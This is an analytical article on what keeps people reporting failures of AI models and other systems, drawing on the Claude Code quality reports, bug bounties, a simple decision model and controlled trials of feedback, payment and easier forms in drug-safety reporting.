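# What keeps users and red-teamers reporting AI model failures

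## How failure reporting works and why reporters stop

A voluntary reporting system lets people report failures or near misses without requiring them to. Pilots use such systems to report mistakes that nearly caused a crash. Doctors and patients send adverse drug reaction reports to drug-safety authorities when they suspect a medicine has caused harm, and security researchers tell software companies about vulnerabilities in their code. AI developers now run similar channels because the public uses a released model in far more ways than any team can test in advance.

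All these channels depend on people who don't have to report, and many of them file once and never again. FixMyStreet is a British website that forwards complaints about potholes and broken streetlights to local councils. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto counted 399,364 reports filed there by 154,957 people between 2007 and 2013, and the median person filed one. Getting a second report from someone is a separate problem from getting the first, and repeat reporting is the most direct measure of whether a reporter stays engaged.

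### One failure from notice to reply

In the spring of 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, thought it had got worse. It forgot why it had made earlier edits, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

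Users can't report failures they don't notice, and many chatbot failures may go unnoticed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The 79% figure overstates how much people miss, because most of the conversations were a single question and answer, so the user sent no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. Users who spot a bad answer and close the window are also counted as giving no sign. When Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 of the prompts on newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence that people now have fewer failures to report. Most of the remaining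 failures were again classed as invisible, but this is weak evidence about how many people notice, because no user ever saw the new answers.

Users who noticed the trouble with Claude Code had to decide whether to report it, either by typing a feedback command inside the program or by posting an example online. Anthropic said of an earlier run of bugs that its privacy controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those that nobody has reported as feedback (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). A report can therefore give the company evidence it would otherwise struggle to get.

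The next step is triage, which sorts incoming reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and urgent. Triage was slow in this case. Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March but had trouble telling them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use of the product nor its internal tests reproduced the problem at first. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together the complaints looked like a general decline. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that individual reports about AI systems often make sense only in aggregate. A single remark that Claude Code felt less intelligent could not have pointed to three causes. Detailed reports still helped, and Anthropic gave part of the credit to people who had posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

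After triage, the developer either fixes the problem or declines to. Anthropic at first kept the lower reasoning default and only made the setting easier to see. After more complaints, it restored the old default on April 7. It fixed the bug on April 10 and withdrew the brevity instruction on April 20. On April 23 it published its explanation, thanked the people who had reported, and reset usage limits for all subscribers. By then, someone who had complained in the second week of March had waited about six weeks for an explanation and had run into another failure, caused by the April 16 change. How Anthropic treated the first report now affects whether that person reports again.

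*Incident Learning Systems* (Sveen, Sarriegi and Gonzalez, 2007) draws on a similar seven-stage chain from industrial safety: identifying an incident, reporting it, prioritizing it, analyzing its causes, finding a solution, telling others, and implementing the solution. Losses compound along the chain, so if each stage passed on 80% of the near misses it received, only about 21% would end in a repair.

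### What an organization can promise

Feedback closure means telling the reporter that the report arrived, what the organization decided and what it changed. AI products tend to do only the first. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, found that most of the tools they inspected gave no indication of what happens to feedback after a user sends it, and some acknowledged it only with a fading check mark. Advice published by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation nonprofit, holds that a thoughtful explanation preserves credibility even when a recommendation is not acted on. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but it is sensible to count a refusal with reasons as closure.

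Immunity is a promise that people who report will not be punished for what their reports reveal, within stated limits. Under the American aviation rules described in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017), the violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the person must report it to NASA in writing within ten days. This protects a pilot who has already made a mistake, but people who test software and AI models need protection for the testing itself. They look for a safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith and within set rules.

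Nobody knows who wrote an anonymous report, so nobody can reply or ask a follow-up question unless the system provides a special way to do so. With a confidential report, the body that receives it knows the author and hides the name from everyone else. NASA chose confidentiality for the aviation reporting system. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* traces that system to a 1974 crash into a mountain that another airline's crew had barely missed six weeks earlier. Full anonymity protects reporters better but makes it hard to reply to them, which is a serious drawback if replies are what bring people back.

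*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI failures, three of which let reporters stay anonymous. Ordinary users may not mind being identifiable. Most of the 13 eBay customers who tried out a feedback form in a study by Frik and colleagues had little objection to it, and some preferred it because the company could then contact them. But they were judging shopping tools, and a researcher whose report shows that they broke a model's terms of use has more at stake.

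### Three channels for AI failures

Anyone who uses the product can use its feedback button. A thumbs-down takes a second and a written comment perhaps a minute, and users usually get a thank-you message or nothing in return. Frik and colleagues found no feedback mechanism in 8 of the 40 AI products they inspected. Some of their test users doubted that product teams would read their feedback. When asked to report something serious, such as harmful content, some skipped the thumbs buttons at first and looked for a more official way to report it.

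A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. They use "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The typical bounty hunter is a security researcher, and most of the work is in finding the flaw, reproducing it and writing it up. The form itself can be short. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has four required fields, while the American cybersecurity agency CISA requires 18 to 20 on its form for security incidents. But if a flaw affects several companies' models, the reporter has to submit it to each company separately.

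In return, the hunter gets money and perhaps public credit if the report passes triage. Vendors should state what they accept in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains publicly how to report a flaw, what is in scope and what the reporter can expect, whether or not the vendor pays for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no such policy at 36% of 264 AI vendors. The exclusions vendors listed most often were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and hallucinations (confident falsehoods), so a person can do all the work of reporting one and receive nothing.

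Red-teaming is deliberate testing of a model by people who try to make it fail. The developer or a contractor recruits the testers, gives them access and sets the topic. The work can take hours or days, often requires specialist knowledge, and usually comes with confidentiality rules. Testers who are paid tend to be paid for their time rather than for each finding. Because reporting is their task, red-teamers almost always file reports during a session. For them, persistence means returning for the next session, or reporting a failure they encounter later when nobody is paying them.

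### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation helps to keep these motives apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of anyone's behavior. Suppose that a person reports if

p·v + r > c + q·L

Here p is the believed chance that the report gets used, v is what that use is worth to the person, and r is any reward. On the other side, c is the effort, q the chance of punishment and L what the punishment would cost. Experience changes p. After n reports, of which k drew an answer, let

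p = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate how often something happens when you start with no idea. The estimate starts at one half and moves toward the share of reports that got an answer. In this example, v is 30 and c is 10.

| Situation | p | p·v + r | c + q·L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, no reward or risk | 1/2 | 15 | 10 | Files |
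| After one silence | 1/3 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| After two silences | 1/4 | 7.5 | 10 | Stops |
| After two silences, with r = 5 | 1/4 | 12.5 | 10 | Files |
| After two silences, payment withdrawn | 1/4 | 7.5 | 10 | Stops |
| First report, with q·L = 10 | 1/2 | 15 | 20 | Never files |

The payment in the fourth row keeps reports coming, which hides the fall in p but does not reverse it. If the developer keeps paying but never answers, p keeps falling, and after four unanswered reports even the paid reporter is indifferent to filing another. If the payment ends then, the gain from reporting is 5 against an effort of 10, so the person is further from filing than when the payments started. Cutting the effort from 10 to 5 changes the balance exactly as much as paying 5 does, and the effect lasts as long as the easier form stays in place.

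A reply raises p, and early replies raise it most. An answer to the first report lifts p to 2/3, and three unanswered reports in a row then bring the person back to indifference. An answer that comes only on the fifth report, after four silences, lifts p to 2/7, which is worth 8.6 and is not enough. With these numbers, a channel has to answer more than one report in three to keep this person reporting over the long run. Someone who has stopped filing gets no new evidence, so a developer that improves its replies will not win back the people it has lost unless it finds some other way to tell them.

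Fear of punishment acts earlier than any of this. At q·L = 10 the person never files a report, so they never get a reply or any other experience that could raise p. Adding the payment of 5 only brings the two sides level at 20. A large enough payment would still overcome the fear, but only because the terms are added. The computer simulation that Sveen and colleagues built from the safety literature instead multiplies feedback, incentives, recriminations and management attention to set the share of incidents that staff report, so harsh recriminations shrink the effect of every incentive. The arithmetic can't show which form is closer to the truth, but the answer matters to anyone who hopes to get frightened people to report by paying them.

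The most similar published model is the "calculus of participation", which Sjoberg and colleagues adopted from voting theory: R = P × B − C, where P rises or falls as a person sees earlier reports succeed or fail. It has no terms for payment or punishment, which matter little when people are reporting potholes. Both models assume that people weigh each report afresh, but many don't. Sjoberg and colleagues concluded that most people who reported a second time would have done so regardless of what happened to their first report.

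The simulation also includes a feedback loop that the one-person model lacks. When reports arrive faster than investigators can handle them, they investigate each one less thoroughly, and poor investigations discourage further reports. A drive for more reports can therefore lower the share that get a proper answer.

### Measuring persistence

The obvious measure of whether people keep reporting is the share who report again within a fixed period. Computing it requires linking reports from the same person, which a fully anonymous system cannot do. The average number of reports per person is a poor substitute because very active users can inflate it. The FixMyStreet mean was 2.58, but one user had filed 2,108 reports. Comparisons between groups also need care. Among people whose first problem was eventually marked as fixed, 24.1% filed again, against 13.6% of the rest, but many in the first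 group had returned to the site to mark the fix themselves and so were plainly keen already. When Sjoberg and colleagues excluded those users and adjusted for other differences, the gap narrowed to 18.2% against 11.6%. A person may also stay interested but not report again because they never meet a second failure.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of exposed users corrects for audience size, but only if it is known who was exposed. In 2012 the American aviation reporting system received 71,540 reports. That is about 6 reports per 100 people when divided by the roughly 1.14 million potential reporters in Connell's figures, most of whom held aviation certificates, but about 32 per 100 when divided by the 222,000 or so working commercial pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. An AI company must likewise choose whether to count registered accounts or people who used the model that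 week.

Two further measures show how a program treats reporters. The share of reports that prove valid shows whether a rise in reports is bringing in more information. Time to reply has to account for reports that never got a reply. Otherwise, a program that answers only a tenth of its reports, all within a day, will look prompt.

The number of reports depends on more than how often a model fails. It is roughly the number of users, times failures per user, times the share of failures that users notice, times the share of those that they report. If a million users have two failures each, notice 20% of them and report 1% of those they notice, they will file 4,000 reports. Doubling the users, the failures per user or the share reported would raise the count to 8,000. If failures halved while the share reported doubled, the count would stay at 4,000 even though the product had become twice as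 reliable. Reports to the American aviation system rose from 45,603 in 2007 to 91,970 in 2016, and the totals alone do not show why. Sveen and colleagues concluded from their simulation that the incident rate is an unsuitable indicator because it can rise or fall whether security improves or worsens, and they recommended watching severity instead.

A neighborhood that files few complaints about fallen trees may have few fallen trees or few people who report them, and duplicate reports can help distinguish the two. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses them to study complaints to city agencies in New York and Chicago. The method uses the first report only to establish that a problem exists, then counts the further reports that arrive before an inspector does and divides by the time between the first report and the inspection.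 If a set of fallen trees drew 20 further reports over a combined 100 days of waiting, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day, and a new problem of that type would wait five days on average for its first report. Some neighborhoods reported similar incidents three times as fast as others.

By this logic, duplicate reports, which bounty programs often treat as waste, make it possible to distinguish people's willingness to report a failure from how often it occurs. The method requires a failure that has a known end date and that many people can encounter and recognize as the same one. The caching bug in Claude Code would qualify, but a false answer that one person got once would not, because nobody else could report it.

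## Controlled trials of feedback, payment and easier forms

A comparison group removes most of the problems with raw report counts. If two groups meet similar failures over the same months, and only one gets a better reply, a payment or an easier form, a difference in their reporting rates is evidence about the effect of that change. The evidence is stronger when people are assigned to the groups at random, because keen reporters are then unlikely to be concentrated in one group. Medical researchers have run a number of such comparisons, mostly on reports of adverse drug reactions.

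### A fuller reply

Between January and March 2006, doctors in western Sweden who reported a drug reaction received either the usual reply or the same reply with added information about the suspect drug from the regional drug information center. Researchers randomized the letters by workplace address, then tracked further reports from the same doctors during those three months and the next six. Of the 49 doctors who got the fuller letter, 39% reported more than once, compared with 22% of the 66 who got the usual one. The P value was 0.039, meaning that a gap at least this wide would occur about 4% of the time if the two letters worked equally well.

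Few trials measure repeat reporting, and the difference in this one rests on very few people. The percentages work out at 19 of the 49 doctors in the fuller-letter group and 14 or 15 in the usual-letter group, and only 14 reproduces the published P value. If the extra information had had no effect, about 10 of the 49 would have reported again, so the difference amounts to eight or nine doctors. One more repeat reporter in the usual-letter group would have raised P to 0.06, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1 percentage point to 34, so the fuller letter may have more than doubled repeat reporting or had almost no effect.

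Even that interval is probably too narrow. The P value matches a calculation that treats each doctor as a separate case, but the trial assigned whole workplaces. Colleagues at one clinic share habits and perhaps a boss who cares about drug safety, so four repeat reporters at one clinic are weaker evidence than four at different clinics.

The trial compared a letter with a longer letter, so both groups got a reply. In the simple model of the reporter's decision, either letter counts as an answer and raises p, the believed chance that a report gets used, by the same amount. Any extra reports must then have another cause, most likely that the longer letter was useful. It gave doctors whose patients had reacted badly to a drug information they would otherwise have had to look up. This is closer to a small non-cash reward than to feedback closure, because the added information was about the drug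 rather than what the authorities had done with the report. Getting a reply instead of none may well make more difference, but testing that would require a group of reporters who get no reply.

It's unclear from the doctors' ratings how the letter worked. On a six-point scale, they rated the fuller letter 4.1 for amount of information and the usual one 3.6, but the researchers found no difference in the ratings for quality or overall impression. If the extra information changed what doctors did, it did so without much improving their opinion of the letter.

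### Two lottery tickets

Swedish doctors were legally required to report serious and fatal drug reactions, but most went unreported. A Swedish doctoral thesis, *Spontaneous reporting of adverse drug reactions Possibilities and limitations*, describes a search of more than 1,300 case records at five hospitals. The search found 107 reactions that doctors were required to report, and only 15 of them were in the national database.

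Researchers in Sweden then tried a small reward. Every doctor in two counties got a personally addressed letter explaining what the reports were for. In one county, the letter also offered two lottery tickets, along with the standard personal reply, to anyone who reported a reaction in the next six months. That county sent 57 reports, 59% more than in the same months of the previous year. The other county sent 49, and its reporting had not changed.

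The 59% rise works out to an increase from about 36 reports to 57. If every report were independent, the ratio of the paid county's change to the control county's would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.8, which includes 1, so chance could account for the difference. One enthusiastic doctor can send several reports, which widens the interval further. With only one county on each side, any other change in the paid county that half-year, such as a new drug or an energetic head of department, could be mistaken for an effect of the tickets.

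Paying for reports did not appear to increase the share of trivial ones. Assessors classed 40% of the 62 suspected reactions reported in the paid county as serious, compared with 32% of the 50 reported in the control county. However, people who report a serious reaction can still be mistaken about its cause.

When the researchers surveyed doctors in the paid county, 80% of those who replied did not believe a small bonus would be a useful way to increase reporting. This is compatible with the rise, since about 21 extra reports from a whole county could easily have come from the other 20% or from doctors who didn't reply. People may also be reluctant to say that a lottery ticket would sway them.

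Skeptics of payment have a respectable theory on their side, which economists call motivation crowding out. People who report out of duty or goodwill find the act itself rewarding, partly because they do it for nothing. A payment can spoil this by turning a favor into a badly paid job, or by making the reporter look as if they did it for the money. If a payment r destroys goodwill worth d, it raises reporting only if r is larger than d. For example, a payment of 5 that destroys goodwill worth 8 leaves a person's motivation to report 3 lower than before, and 8 lower if the payment ends and the goodwill doesn't come back. Small payments are the riskiest on this theory, since even a token sum can change what the act means while adding little incentive.

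The lottery data test only part of the theory. Two tickets are a token payment, so if small rewards generally drive volunteers away, reports from the paid county should have fallen. They rose, which is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, though the interval allows for a slight fall relative to the control county. The rise in the total also doesn't rule out that some doctors stopped reporting out of distaste while others started. The theory's most worrying prediction is about what people do after payment ends, which six months of paid reporting can't show. The tickets also came with a personal letter and may have felt more like a thank-you present than a fee, so this result is weak evidence about bug bounties that pay for each valid finding.

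### Several changes at once

Evans, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an intervention incident aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting*, gave ten South Australian hospital units a package of education, easier reporting, the option of anonymity, and feedback. Staff could fill in a one-page form or ring a call center. Ten other units served as controls. The researchers did not assign units at random, but they measured reporting in both groups before the package began.

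The package led to 60.3 more reports per 10,000 occupied bed days on the wards (95% interval 23.8 to 96.8), or five or six more a month for a full 30-bed ward. Nurses made almost all of these additional reports. Emergency departments had 39.5 more reports per 10,000 attendances. Doctors there also reported more, though from a low starting point.

These numbers are much larger than the Swedish ones, but the study's design can't show which part of the package produced them. Four components that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and Evans and colleagues observed only two of them, one with all four components and one with none. The short form may have produced the whole increase by itself. Or the feedback may have mattered a great deal, but only after the training had told staff that the form existed.

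A different design could separate the effects of the components without more units. If researchers gave each of 16 units a different combination of the four components, each component would be present in eight units and absent in eight, so they could estimate all four effects from the same units. The estimates might still be too imprecise to use. Evans and colleagues found that reporting rates varied considerably between types of unit, and such differences can easily hide the effect of one component.

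Anonymous reports also rose, by 20.2 per 10,000 bed days and emergency attendances combined. The promise of anonymity may not explain the increase, because anonymous reports would rise with the total even if staff were no more likely to withhold their names. Some anonymous reporters might also have signed if the form had required it. Personal replies cannot have prompted these reports, though, because nobody can write back to an anonymous reporter.

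Staff in the package units sent 1,005 reports on the one-page form and 264 through the call center. The same people could use either route, so this is decent evidence that they preferred the form. It doesn't show how many of the 1,005 reports they would have made without the form.

### Letters to everyone

The drug-safety center for western Sweden also tested whether it could raise reporting by writing to doctors and nurses, whether or not they had reported anything before. It randomized all 151 primary care clinics in the region. In January, May and September 2008, it sent staff at 77 of them a one-page letter that described a recent case and explained what to report and how. Those clinics filed 79 reports that year and the other 74 filed 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). One clinic filed 20 of the 79 reports, and without it the two groups' totals would have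 been nearly equal.

The trial's null result is weak evidence that letters don't work. The letters had little opportunity to have an effect. In a survey afterwards, only 29% of respondents at the clinics on the mailing list said they had received one, compared with 19% at the other clinics. The trial was also small. The researchers calculated its power at 17%, so they had about a one in six chance of detecting a true effect as large as the difference they saw.

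The researchers did find a difference in which reactions people reported. Clinics on the mailing list sent 37 reports of the kinds requested under Swedish rules, meaning reactions that are serious, unexpected or linked to a new drug, while the others sent 15 (P = 0.048). The previous year's figures make it doubtful that letters may improve the quality of reports, as the researchers suggested. The same two groups had already sent 30 and 19 such reports in 2007, before any letters went out. The letters don't seem to have made anyone more selective, since the share of all reports that were of these kinds barely changed at the mailing-list clinics, from 48% to 47%, and fell from 35% to 29% at the control clinics.

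This null result doesn't conflict with the trial of fuller replies. Those replies went to people who had just reported, whereas the 2008 letters went to everyone, and 84 of the 151 clinics filed no reports that year. Such a circular is mainly an attempt to prompt a first report.

### An easier form tested by itself

A trial can avoid the problem with packages by giving both groups the same support and only one group the thing being tested. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, did this at 367 health facilities that treat people with HIV. Pharmacists trained staff at every facility to report by paper and web form, and all facilities got the same posters and six months of reminders. At 184 randomly chosen facilities, the pharmacists also introduced a reporting app and helped interested staff install it on their own phones.

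Over a median of about three years, the facilities with the app filed 10.6 reports per 100,000 patient-months of treatment, against 5.9 at the others (rate ratio 1.73, 95% interval 1.26 to 2.37). Staff at 8% of the control facilities also used the app, which would tend to shrink the difference slightly. The gap was at least as wide in the second year as in the first, although the reminders had stopped by then. That fits the simple model's prediction for what happens when reporting takes less effort. It doesn't show whether a campaign's effect lasts after the campaign ends.

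The trial did not follow individual reporters, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether people kept reporting. Among facilities with the app, 48% filed at least one report, compared with 40% of those without it. This ratio is only 1.2, so a good part of the increase in reports probably came from facilities that would have reported something anyway and now reported more. Several people work at each facility, so its repeat reports may have come from different people.

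Most of the additional reports concerned milder reactions. Reports of non-serious reactions nearly doubled, while the ratio for serious ones was 1.22 (interval 0.83 to 1.78). Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers tend to report serious reactions whatever the method. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because 86% of reportable reactions at the five Swedish hospitals never reached the database. Something other than the form, such as fear of blame, may discourage reports of serious cases. The trial may also have been too imprecise to show whether the effect was smaller for serious reactions, since their interval includes the overall ratio of 1.73.

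Reports increased, but many of the serious ones that reviewers sampled lacked the date the reaction began or its outcome. Assessors need both to judge whether the drug was responsible. The trial has not shown whether the app made reports more or less complete.

Kiguba and colleagues also describe a small trial of a reporting app in Laos, which shows why trial size matters. It compared one hospital with 31 health workers to another with 34 for four months and found a rate ratio of 10.5, with an interval from 3 to 54. The analysis did not account for each group being a single hospital. It is more believable that an app raises reporting by three-quarters than that it raises it tenfold.

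### The pooled evidence

The broadest summary is *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), published by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The reviewers searched the literature up to October 2022 and found 15 studies that met their standards. They rated their confidence in each result on a scale from high to very low, and rated none above low.

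| Change tested | Studies | Ratio of reports to usual practice (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education session, reminder card and report form | 5 randomized | 3.00 (1.53 to 5.90) | Low |
| Discharge form with questions on drug reactions | 1 randomized | 2.06 (1.11 to 3.83) | Low |
| Letters or emails to clinics | 2 randomized | 1.28 (0.42 to 3.91) | Very low |
| Pay combined with fines, education or reminders | 2 before-and-after | 4.29 (0.32 to 56.76) | Very low |
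| Pay and fines plus new regulations | 1 before-and-after | 1.43 (0.54 to 3.79) | Very low |
| Forms in bulletins and prescription pads, or a link in patient records | 2 before-and-after | 1.95 (1.33 to 2.85) | Very low |
| Redesigned online form | 1 before-and-after | 1.80 (1.15 to 2.80) | Very low |
| Pharmacist who looks for cases on the ward | 1 non-randomized | 11.07 (6.24 to 21.38) | Very low |

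The study with the largest ratio is the least informative about volunteers, because a pharmacist found and counted the cases by joining ward rounds, questioning staff and patients, and reading charts. It shows how much goes unreported but very little about how to get people to report it.

Education has the most support, but the evidence is narrower than five trials would suggest, because four of them took place in the same 15 groups of Portuguese hospitals and outpatient centers. Researchers first randomized the groups and taught doctors in one trial and pharmacists in another. Later they re-randomized the four groups that had received the teaching, two to workshops and two to telephone calls, with the other 11 as controls. Another review, *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues,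 2024), found an odds ratio of 4.74, but it pooled the same five trials by a different method, so it is not independent confirmation.

The results vary so much that the average isn't a good guide to what a new program would achieve. In the figures that Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues collected, a telephone call of three to eight minutes left Portuguese doctors' reporting almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.02). Two half-hour sessions with a reminder card and a form raised it tenfold. Workshops did better than calls overall, though their effect shrank over the following year. On this evidence, spending time with people in person matters more than simply contacting them.

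Even a threefold increase starts from a low rate. Shalviri and colleagues give the example of a rise from 80 reports per 1,000 practitioners a year to 240, which would take the average practitioner from one report in about twelve years to one in about four. At that rate, most of the reports that education adds must be a practitioner's first, or the first in a long while. The review did not set out to collect data on repeat reporting.

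The discharge form was tested in a French trial in which hospital units swapped methods after eight weeks. Doctors already completed a standard form for each departing patient, and the tested version added questions about when a drug reaction occurred and how it developed. Reporting doubled. The added questions saved doctors separate paperwork but also reminded them of drug reactions at every discharge, so the trial can't show how much each effect contributed to the increase.

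For payment, the pooled interval of 0.32 to 56.76 is compatible with anything from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of more than fiftyfold. It combines two hospital programs, neither of which had a comparison group. A program in China paid doctors 1% of salary for reporting and fined them twice that for failing to report a reaction. One in Spain also paid 1% of salary, but added twice-yearly meetings and reminder cards. At a third hospital, in Saudi Arabia, reports rose about sevenfold after it offered pharmacists monthly awards, a day's leave and better odds of an extra month's salary, also without a comparison group. Shalviri and colleagues left out the lottery-ticket experiment because it had only one county in each group. These programs provide little evidence on whether pay displaces goodwill. The fines in China made reporting compulsory, and the Spanish hospital changed several things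 at once.

No study in the review counted false reports. This is a serious gap for anyone considering payment, because paying per report rewards bad reports as well as good ones unless somebody checks them. For education, there is some indirect evidence that the additional reports were not mostly noise, since reports in which the drug was definitely or probably to blame rose 2.48-fold, nearly as much as total reports. The payment studies did not report this figure.

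Shalviri and colleagues list feedback to reporters among the common ways of raising reporting, but none of their comparisons tests it. They do not list the Swedish trial of fuller replies as included, excluded or pending, although its design seems to fit their criteria. The closest trial, which they list as ongoing, uses audit with feedback to encourage nurses to report medication errors. Audit with feedback usually means showing staff figures on their own performance rather than answering a person who has sent in a report.

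## What happens to reporting after a campaign or payment ends

Few researchers keep counting reports for long after a campaign ends, so a temporary rise can look the same as a lasting one in published results. Wales has tried both a one-year program and a permanent one, which makes it useful for comparing the two. In April 2000, 477 family doctors and 261 pharmacists there enrolled in a twelve-month distance-learning course on drug safety that earned them educational credits. Reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 224 in the year before the course to 767 during it, then fell to 249 the year after. The share of appropriate reports rose and fell with the total, so the course doesn't seem to have lastingly improved people's judgment of what to report either. Bracchi (2005), who also compared Wales with a region in northern England, called the improvement significant but perhaps short-lived.

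A small fee for reports also had no lasting effect in Ireland. Feely, Moriarty and O'Connor offered the fee in a study published in 1990, and its effect had disappeared within six weeks of the fee ending, according to Deslandes, Bracchi and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in suspected adverse drug reaction reporting via the yellow card scheme*. The simple model of the reporter's decision predicts this if a reward doesn't change how people view reporting.

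The Welsh figures don't support the more pessimistic theory that rewards permanently destroy goodwill. If the credits had done that, reports should have fallen below 224 after the course ended, but they stayed 11% above it. This is weak evidence about cash, which may do more damage than credits.

### Campaigns that faded

Reporting in a pediatric division in Israel fell back to zero after a campaign ended, according to *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* (Kronenfeld, Gamsu and colleagues, 2019). The three-month campaign in 2016 used posters, a lecture, a reporting sheet in every patient's record, weekly text messages and playful emails that passed on lessons from recent reports. Staff had filed no reports in the previous year. They filed 46 during the campaign, 20 in the next six months and none in the six months after that, though the number of patients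 and prescriptions barely changed. When the campaign ended, staff lost both their reminders and the emails' feedback on what had been learned from reports.

Two of the same researchers worked on another Israeli campaign, which had a comparison group. Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, randomly picked one of three hospitals for five months of posters, lectures, twice-weekly visits and text messages. Reports there rose steeply, then fell almost to their old level over the next nine months and ended below those of the other two hospitals. The size of the rise is hard to interpret because only the campaign hospital had reporting binders on its wards. Of its 288 reports, 285 came through the binders and 3 through the government website, which all three hospitals could use. The other two hospitals filed 48 reports on the website.

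The fall in reporting is more informative than the rise because it happened while the binders with the easy form were still available. Staff also hadn't forgotten what they had learned. At the end of the nine months, they gave less weight to excuses such as not knowing how to report than they had before the campaign. Kronenfeld and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier hospital study, in which reporting cards in patients' charts and regular spoken reminders raised reports about fivefold. Reports dropped quickly when the reminders stopped, although the cards were still in the charts.

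These results show that the simple model is incomplete. Its prediction that an easier form keeps working depends on people considering a report every time they notice a failure, but a busy nurse may never think of it. An easier form reduces the effort for people already considering a report, while a reminder leads more people to consider one.

In the Ugandan trial, the gap in reporting between clinics with and without the app lasted after reminders ended, perhaps because the app was on people's own phones. *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Costa Santos and Cruz-Correia, 2016) counted reports for two years before and after hospitals in northern Portugal added a link to the reporting form inside their electronic patient records. In hospitals that had never had a reporting campaign, reports rose from 47 in the year before the link to 146 in the first year after it, then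 fell to 110 in the second. Across all the hospitals with the link, however, the second-year total was only 132, compared with 120 in the year before the link.

The same Portuguese center had better short-term results from workshops. The places that hosted them sent 24 reports in the year before, 257 in the first year after, and 68 in the second. When the center ran workshops again in 2007, reports rose from 40 to 106 and then fell to 30. Each additional report cost about €20 in the first round of workshops and €124 in the 2007 round. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues found that staff were less receptive because they already knew the subject. This is a problem for anyone who plans to repeat a campaign whenever its effect wears off.

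In a German study, reporting declined more slowly, and the decline is harder to explain. Tabali, Jeschke and colleagues (2009), in *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, followed 38 doctors who combined conventional and alternative medicine, for 21 months before and 21 months after a 90-minute individual training session. Before the training, the doctors together filed about 5.5 reports a month. The published medians and quartiles imply that they filed 83 reports in the first four months after it, then 54, 63, 62 and 26 in the following four-month periods, which add up to the published total of 288. The gain was still large in months 13 to 16 but nearly gone in the last four, when the doctors filed 6.5 reports a month.

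Four months is a short time to judge such a small group. If the reports were independent, the final rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter below the old one to 80% above it. The drop from the previous period is much clearer. It happened even though the program paid €15 per report and its staff phoned doctors to confirm that reports had arrived and told them what was already known about the drug and the reaction. Seven doctors who had reported before the training never reported again during the study.

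### Programs that kept their gains

The American programs that held on to their gains mostly involved residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. They were reporting safety events of all kinds, including near misses. At a California children's hospital with 39 resident positions, Vijayan and Limon (2022), in *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, introduced one change after another:

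| Phase | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| Before the program | 0.6 |
| Lectures on safety and reporting | 5.8 |
| Resident reports added to the board's scorecard | 8.8 |
| A reply to each report, with news of any action taken | 12.3 |
| A $10 prize for the best proposed solution | 16.6 |

The lectures came with a larger increase (5.2 reports a month) than the replies (3.5), although Vijayan and Limon credit the replies with the most significant increase. The replies were added to the earlier changes, so their separate effect is unknown. The gain held for six months after the study.

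According to the paper's text, reports did not increase further after the hospital offered the prize, but the average in its table rises from 12.3 to 16.6. The table is probably right, because multiplying each phase's average by its length gives 313 reports, almost the published total of 314. If the final phase had averaged 12.3, the total would be about 22 short. The increase doesn't show that the prize worked, because reports had risen in every earlier phase too. Only the best solution won the $10, so most reports earned nothing.

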